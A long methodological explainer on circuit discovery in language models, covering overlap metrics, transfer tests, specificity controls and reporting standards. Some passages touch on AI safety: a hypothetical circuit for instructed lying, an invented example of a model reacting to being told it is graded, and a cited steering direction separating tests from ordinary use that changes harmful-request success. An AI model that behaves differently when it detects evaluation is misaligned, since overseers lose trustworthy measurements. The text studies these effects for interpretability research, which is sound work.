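Cosine similarity and overlap are not well suited to measuring changes in strength. Cosine similarity ignores a signal's magnitude. Overlap only records whether a signal is in the set, so when a signal weakens and drops below the cut-off, it can look as if the circuit has changed.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored every connection separately for each prompt, using a variant of integrated gradients. Prompts with the same template had similar circuits, but the size of those circuits' effects on the output varied a lot. Where the effect was larger, the most important connections contributed much more, while the minor ones contributed only slightly more.

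This also affects circuits of a fixed size. When the effect is weak, the important connections stand out less, so the top 800 account for a smaller share of the total score than when the effect is strong. The circuit then seems to explain the weak prompt badly, even if the model computes the answer the same way.

### The template can matter more than the task

Wu and colleagues also compared prompts across templates. In one task, subject–verb agreement, the model should follow "The books on the table" with a plural verb. They took 1,000 prompts in different templates, found a circuit for each prompt, and calculated the overlap between every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks,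 one of which used name prompts.

This result is informative because it includes the within-group overlap. Circuits found from different samples of the same kind of prompt also differ, so low overlap between two templates means little unless compared with the overlap within each template.

Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in endless ways. Their results don't go that far. Several templates shared two circuits, which is manageable, and new templates might use one of the two. The results better support a practical warning that a circuit found on one prompt may have the opposite effect on another. In one case, they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model favoured singular verbs.

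They also tested whether sparse models, trained so that most weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but on one of the two coding tasks, overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The circuits may have become more alike simply because the model had fewer parts to build them from.

### Why overlap is weak evidence

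Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits do different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs that both solve the name task with perfect accuracy but have an overlap of only 0.041. If a network contains several sufficient circuits for one task, a search on a reworded prompt may find a different one. Perfect accuracy is a lenient standard, though, because it requires the right name to score highest but not by the same margin as in the full model.

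High overlap doesn't prove that two prompts use the same mechanism either. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the known name circuit in GPT-2 small and added sentences that repeat the correct name. The standard account says that the circuit removes repeated names and outputs the one that remains, so it should fail when both names are repeated. Yet the circuit did better than the full model:

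| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

New circuits found on the two variants contained all the original heads, and their connections overlapped with the original ones by 92 and 85 per cent. The few additional connections were crucial. To test the original circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. This removes the paths through which the heads that detect repetition would pick up the second mention of the correct name. Those heads then detect only the wrong name as repeated, so the circuit suppresses that name and produces the correct answer because of how it was tested.

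The number of circuits also depends on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. He then measured the rank correlation between the scores for each pair of kinds. Linking kinds with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, such as problems in which the first number has more digits. A threshold of 0.4 gave one family, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind became its own family.

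A chain of links can also join problems that have little in common. If a problem has a correlation of 0.6 with a second, and the second has the same correlation with a third, the correlation between the first and third can be as low as −0.28. It's safer to show the whole correlation matrix than to report how many circuits there are.

Finally, an overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets that each contain 5 per cent of a model's connections would overlap by about 0.03 on average. But circuits are not random draws from all units. In Llama-3.2-3B, a circuit with 10 per cent of the components has 70 members. If two such circuits both contain all 28 MLP blocks and share no attention heads, their overlap is 28/112, or 0.25. A baseline that ignores component type would make this look like a meaningful similarity between the tasks.

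### Running one prompt's circuit on another

A more direct test is whether a circuit found on one prompt still works on the other. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the task itself. For example, a name prompt could mention three people instead of two.

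They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5 per cent of connections, and tested it on 200 others. The measure was faithfulness, which is recovery for a whole circuit: the share of the output difference that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual prompt. For variants i and j:

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on j − faithfulness of circuit i on j

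They counted the transfer from i to j as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs in both directions, counting each model separately.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
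| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. A one-way transfer may mean that one circuit contains the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked on problems with two, but the circuit for two did not work on problems with three. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

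Of the 136 pairs, 101 involve objects and boxes, so the totals reflect that one task more than tasks in general. The criterion also counts a shortfall just above the noise the same as a very large one. Some shortfalls were large. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

Overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. For circuits of equal size, this means the two share about 62, 71 and 70 per cent of their connections. Overlap therefore didn't separate one-way from two-way transfer, and the 0.45 median comes from only seven pairs. Overlap was more useful on the list task in Qwen, where it fell from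 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer weakened as overlap fell.

### One faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between the prompts. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing equal numbers of addition problems and questions about objects and boxes. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit.

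The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent were only in the boxes circuit and 2 per cent were in neither. High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts therefore doesn't show that one mechanism handles them all.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which connections matter for each prompt, cluster the prompts by these patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. When the data mixed different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task.

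Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, clustering largely separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in four cases and partly in a fifth, while random splits of the prompts produced such specialisation in two. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat a random split. The researchers also specified the number of clusters within a task, which someone investigating unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know.

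### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Even a circuit that transfers across every wording may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani found this problem in component circuits, but they also studied neurons and learned features. They tested five models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B) on name prompts, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

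Each task's circuit consists of the units that recur in at least half of 1,000 single-prompt circuits. Li and Subramani defined three measures, using 200 new prompts for the second and third:

reuse = average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the task's circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

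"Removing" again means setting outputs to zero. The random set comes from outside the circuit and should match it in size and type of component. Comparing the two controls for the damage that removing any large set would do.

Suppose normal accuracy is 100 per cent, removing the task's circuit lowers it to 30, and removing a random set lowers it to 80. Necessity is (80 − 30)/100 = 0.5, so the circuit clearly matters more than a random set. But if removing other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy by an average of 65 points, the specificity gap is only 70 − 65 = 5 points.

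The table gives median reuse, along with necessity and the specificity gap, both averaged over tasks and models. The researchers scored units by integrated gradients and by relevance patching, which computes the gradient with modified rules.

| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
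| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. This pattern held when activations were replaced with their averages instead of zero. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The 5.4-point gap for relevance patching came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

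### When the random control runs out of MLP blocks

The necessity of 0.56 is less convincing than it looks, because it is often impossible to draw a matching random set. With integrated gradients, the circuit for an addition prompt contained, on average, all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, 23.7 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and 35.1 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. A control drawn from the remaining components can't have the same number of MLP blocks, so it must contain fewer components or more attention heads. Part of the measured necessity may only reflect that removing almost every MLP block does more damage than removing a few heads.

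This also helps to explain the tiny specificity gap. A circuit with 10 per cent of a model's components can include most of its MLP blocks, and removing those would ruin performance on nearly any task. The gap fairly describes such circuits, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks task-specific mechanisms. Using neurons as the components avoids this problem because a model has hundreds of thousands of them, which makes it easy to find a matching random set.

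High reuse is also weak evidence that a circuit reflects a skill, because circuits can evidently be consistent before the model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed a sixth model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

### The scoring method can matter more than the task

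The two scoring methods found quite different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits found for two different tasks using integrated gradients. If the circuits are of similar size, those from the two methods have about 37 per cent in common, and those for the two tasks have about 72 per cent in common.

Errors in attribution scores are probably part of the reason, but the methods also tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma models, integrated gradients produced circuits that were 93.5 and 98.5 per cent MLP blocks. If a method ranks MLP blocks highly on any prompt, the circuits it finds for different tasks will resemble one another. The overlap between two tasks' circuits therefore depends on the method as well as the model. Finding the same circuit with both methods would be stronger evidence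 than finding it twice with one.

### What the tasks share

Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into components common to both and components unique to each, to see whether the task-specific part of a circuit was hidden among the shared components. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt.

Removing the common part did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the part unique to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since removing its unique part cut accuracy on addition by 95 per cent but accuracy on other tasks by only 25 per cent. This method can therefore find a task-specific part of a component circuit, at least for a task as distinctive as arithmetic.

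In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. These heads seem to serve a general purpose, but the study doesn't examine what the 14 MLP blocks do. The blocks might perform the same operation every time or use different neurons for different tasks, and the results for neurons make the second possibility plausible.

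### Neurons and learned features

Low reuse means that most neurons in a prompt's circuit are not shared across the task's prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, each circuit contains about 24,000 neurons, of which on average about 2,240 recur in at least half of a task's prompts. The specificity gap comes from removing only these recurring neurons, so it does not show whether the rest are specific to the task, the wording or the particular names and numbers in the prompt.

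Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons, using sparse autoencoders with 16,000 features per layer in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, with most of the improvement coming from the addition task. Component reuse was at least 91 per cent on every task. The specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3 per cent for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and −0.2 per cent for components. Feature circuits achieved a similar gap to neuron circuits with about a tenth as many units. Larger dictionaries didn't increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

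The name prompts show that features can be consistent across prompts without being needed for the answer. The task's circuit contained 256 features, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. But removing the top 10 per cent of features for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

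That explanation is plausible, but one removal takes out 256 shared features and the other takes out the top 10 per cent, which is between about 1,000 and 3,000 features. Removing a random set as large as the top 10 per cent would show how much of the damage is due to the number of features removed. The experiment also keeps the part of each activation that the dictionary can't rebuild, which accounts for up to 53 per cent of the variance in some layers. Information about the names could survive there after the 256 shared features are removed.

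### What it takes to claim that a prompt engages a circuit

Suppose a researcher adds an instruction to lie, finds that the same 60 components matter in nearly every example, and shows that removing them stops the lying. These results would show that the model needs the components in order to lie, but not that they form a circuit specific to deception. Li and Subramani's component circuits would pass the same tests, yet removing a circuit found on science questions might stop the lying just as effectively.

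The stronger claim requires that disabling the circuit impairs lying more than disabling circuits from other tasks does, and that the circuit still works when the instruction uses another template. If it fails on the new template, the finding may still be correct for the original wording, and the claim should specify that wording. The claim should also specify the units and the scoring method, because in these studies changing either could reverse the conclusion about specificity or replace most of the circuit.

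For a single prompt, tracing the signals may be more useful than listing the components. Head 9 in layer 9 would be on the list for both orders of the names, and only the signals show that it finds the answer in two different ways. It is unknown whether this works for behaviour such as lying. All the evidence here comes from tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani's models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest model in the transfer tests has 8 billion.

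## How do the tests combine in one comparison?

The same prompt edit can look like a general shift when we measure activations and like a localised change when we patch them. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A researcher gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions that each include the option "not sure". The model answers every question three times, each time with a different line in the same place:

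- Neutral: "Here is the next question for you."
- Grading: "Your answer to this will be graded."
- Unrelated: "The kitchen will be closed on Friday."

The three lines have the same number of tokens. The output is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of "not sure". The grading line raises it by 2.0 compared with the neutral line, so the model becomes more willing to commit to an answer. The researcher picks 12 attention heads using half of the questions and tests them on the other half:

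| What changes | Change in output (logits) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt, from neutral to grading | 2.0 | 1 |
| The 12 chosen heads | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 random heads from the same layers | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Everything except the 12 chosen heads | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| The 12 chosen heads, with activations from the unrelated-line run | 0.05 | 0.025 |

### How much of the change is general

At one layer, the mean difference vector from neutral to grading has length 1.00, and its cosine with the mean difference vector from neutral to unrelated is 0.8. Since 0.8 squared is 0.64, 64 per cent of the grading vector's squared length lies along the direction in which the unrelated line moves the activations. The other 36 per cent is at right angles to it.

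Subtracting the same neutral run to get both vectors can inflate this overlap, because any quirk of the neutral line then appears in both. If the three lines moved the activations equally far in three perpendicular directions, the two difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5, and 25 per cent of the squared length would seem to be shared. Using a different neutral line for each subtraction avoids this.

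The cosine also ignores how far the unrelated line moves the activations. If the unrelated line's difference vector has length 0.8, it accounts for all of the shared part. If the length is 0.1, the grading line moves the activations eight times as far in the same direction, and calling that part general would be misleading. Suppose the length is close to 0.8 and the cosine stays the same with separate neutral lines.

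None of this shows which part of the change affects the output. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied hints such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. They measured the average change that fine-tuning made to a model's activations on multiple-choice questions without hints. When they added this change to the original model's activations, it gave the hinted answer on 87 per cent of hinted questions, up from 18 per cent. The average change on other kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with this one, but adding it produced the hinted answer only 28 per cent of the time.

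### How much of the effect is localised

Patching the 12 heads from the grading run into the neutral run recovers 1.5 of the 2.0 logits, or 75 per cent. This figure comes from questions that weren't used to choose the heads, so lucky selection can't explain it. Patching 12 random heads in the same layers recovers only 0.1 logits, so the recovery depends on which heads are patched.

The 12 heads might still respond to any added line, so the researcher also patches in their activations from the run with the unrelated line. That recovers only 0.05, so the effect depends on changes specific to the grading line in these heads. The researcher should also report how far the unrelated line alone moves the output, because that line could act through other components.

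Real heads can fail this kind of control. In one experiment in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, copying a head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the activation from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised that log probability by 1.338, so the head carried something about the prompt other than the instruction to add.

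A stricter control uses two source prompts that should push the output in opposite directions. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B two arbitrary words and tested whether it would continue with the first (rule ABA) or the second (rule ABB). Without examples, it followed ABA 1 per cent of the time. Patching 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten ABA examples raised this to 56 per cent, while patching random heads left it below 1 per cent. Patching the same 16 heads from a run with ABB examples made the model continue with the second word, so the heads must carry information about the rule.

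### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

To measure the effect of everything else, the researcher runs the model on the grading prompt but holds the 12 heads at their neutral activations. All the later components recompute their outputs. The output is still 0.6 above its neutral value, although 2.0 − 1.5 would leave only 0.5. The discrepancy is an interaction:

total = effect through the heads + effect through everything else + interaction

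2.0 = 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.1

A negative interaction means that the two groups can each supply a little of the same effect. Adding the heads' changes to the neutral run raises the output by 1.5, but removing them from the grading run lowers it by only 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4.

An interaction of 0.1 is no larger than the effect of random heads, so it could also be noise. Real interactions can be much larger, such as the −2.52 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between GPT-2 small's circuit for names and the other heads.

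### The verdict

The grading line mostly shifts the activations in the same direction as an unrelated line about a kitchen would, and this general shift apparently does little to the output. The grading line's effect on the output is mostly localised, with about three quarters of it running through 12 heads. Those heads have almost no effect when their activations come from the run with the unrelated line.

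This doesn't yet show that the heads represent being tested, because they might just respond to the word "graded". A line such as "The eggs in this box are graded" would help separate these possibilities. If the grading line also changed the prompt's layout, the researcher would need a two-by-two design like Devbunova's.

Gupta and colleagues found that the effect was similarly concentrated in real models. On questions where a hint had changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested, they reset eight heads to their activations without the hint. This restored the correct answer in 92 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, while resetting random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8 per cent. None of the test cases had been used to choose the heads, except for a fifth of those in Llama.

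These percentages aren't directly comparable with a recovery of 0.75 in logits. A patch can restore an answer without undoing the whole change in its logit, so counting answers may make the effect look more concentrated than it is. The patches also reset the heads to their values from a run with no hint, so they don't test whether an unrelated sentence would change the same heads.

An effect can also be localised in multiple-choice answers without being localised in free text. When Gemma-2-2b answered open questions, patching its circuit reversed only 15.6 per cent of the changed answers, compared with 1.3 to 7.1 per cent for random heads. The corresponding circuit in Llama did barely better than random heads.

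### When the general-shift reading fits better

Now suppose that the 12 chosen heads recover only 0.3, while 12 random heads recover 0.25. The model has 96 heads, and attention accounts for the whole effect of 2.0. If every head contributed equally, any 12 would recover 2.0 × 12/96 = 0.25, so the chosen heads do barely better than an equal share. Recovery rises steadily as more heads are included, to 0.57 with 24, 1.06 with 48 and 2.0 with all 96.

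The general-shift reading therefore fits better, although the curve shows only that the effect is spread over many heads. If the unrelated line also raises the output by nearly 2.0, the effect is general as well as widespread. If it raises the output by only 0.1, the effect is widespread but specific to grading, and neither reading fully describes it.

Qwen-2.5-14B was an intermediate case in the hint experiments. Eight heads restored 44 per cent of the answers and 16 heads restored 58 per cent. Random sets of 16 heads averaged at most 11 per cent across the models tested, so the chosen heads mattered. However, the effect was less concentrated than in the smaller models.

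### How a circuit could still be hidden

The researcher may have counted the wrong units, because a change spread across many heads can still be concentrated in one other component. Suppose one early MLP block writes a signal that all 96 heads read. Patching 12 heads passes on only their share of it, since the other 84 still receive the neutral signal. Patching the MLP block instead would recover the full 2.0. A search over whole components could similarly miss a change concentrated in particular neurons, learned features or a direction in the residual stream.

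An intervention can also be too weak. Nayan and colleagues found that the effect of a direction separating tests from ordinary use depended on the intervention's strength. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along this direction at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while matched random vectors had no such effect.

Redundancy can also hide a circuit. If the researcher ranked the heads only by removing their changes, the 12 chosen might include none of the heads that can stand in for one another.

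Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show how large this problem can be. Removing the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because backup heads compensated. To find the backups, the team measured the effect of removing each remaining head, both before and after removing the main three, and ranked the heads by how much the effect increased. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. But this approach requires a set of main heads to remove first, and a researcher who has found only a gradual recovery curve may not have one.

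Before accepting a general shift, it's therefore worth repeating the search with MLP blocks and smaller units, and ranking them both by the effect of adding their changes and by the effect of removing them. The table summarises what each result suggests about the two readings.

| Test | Favours a localised change | Favours a general shift | Leaves the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the difference vectors of the two lines | Low cosine, with the change confined to a few units | High cosine and similar lengths | High cosine when both vectors subtract the same neutral line |
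| Measure the unrelated line's effect on the output | Close to zero | Close to the grading line's effect | Smaller, but the unrelated line is also less surprising |
| Patch the chosen heads on new questions | Most of the effect | Little more than random heads | About half of the effect |
| Patch matched random heads | Almost nothing | About as much as the chosen heads | Results too variable to separate the two sets |
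| Hold the chosen heads at neutral and let the rest change | Little effect remains | Almost all the effect remains | Almost all remains, yet the chosen heads also recover it alone |
| Patch the chosen heads from the unrelated-line run | Almost nothing | As much as from the grading run, and no more than random heads | As much as from the grading run, but far more than random heads |
| Add heads in order of rank | Steep rise, then flat | Steady rise close to the random curve | Little recovery until many heads are in place, then a jump |
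| Repeat with other kinds of unit | A few units recover most of the effect | Recovery remains gradual | The search covers only some kinds of unit |

### What a report should state

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose ten requirements for explaining shifts in a model's behaviour. The requirements mainly concern changes between two versions of a model, although the paper counts prompting as a possible cause. Most also apply to prompt comparisons, but one that doesn't apply directly is identifying when during training the change first appeared. For a prompt, the closest equivalent is probably identifying the earliest layer and token at which the relevant difference appears.

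The team demonstrate the standards on a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Its rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent on 93 prompts about emergencies. A second model, which plays the same role as the unrelated line, was fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice and showed no significant change from the original. Patching activations from the original model into layer 22 of the harmful model's 24 raised the rate to 22.6 per cent, recovering about 65 per cent of the drop.

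This is good evidence that the difference at layer 22 affects the advice, but weak evidence that the change is localised there. A patch so close to the output carries the results of nearly all the earlier layers. The control patch at layer 3 had no such effect, but 21 fine-tuned layers followed it and could reproduce the harmful behaviour. Patches at neighbouring late layers would have been a better comparison.

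Adapted to prompts, a report should state:

- The full text of every prompt, the token positions compared, and where to find the code and data.
- The output measure and the raw change under both the edit and its unrelated control. A second measure can change the conclusion. In the medical example, a judge model rated the patched answers slightly safer than the original model's, although urgent-care recommendations had recovered only partly.
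- The length of each difference vector, the cosine between them, the layer, and the neutral prompts subtracted.
- The units searched, how the researcher ranked them, and which examples served for selection and which for testing.
- What replaced each activation. Setting it to zero or to an average can push it by very different amounts, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats as different doses of the same intervention.
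- The effect of the chosen units, matched random units, everything else, and the chosen units patched from the unrelated run, all with confidence intervals.
- How stable the selection is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests resampling the data at least 100 times and requiring an average overlap above 0.8 between the circuits found. Two sets of 12 heads need 11 heads in common to pass, because 10 in common gives only 10/14, or 0.71.
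- Which claims rest on correlation and which on an intervention.
- How far the claim extends. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives, or claiming generality from one set of prompts. Language models that rated up to 186 claims for the study judged between 34 and 51 per cent of them to go beyond the evidence, though agreement between raters was only moderate.
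- Any test that is missing or that failed a rule set in advance. The checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) counts missing or unclear evidence as a failure, and Gupta and colleagues list several of their own rules that the results didn't meet.
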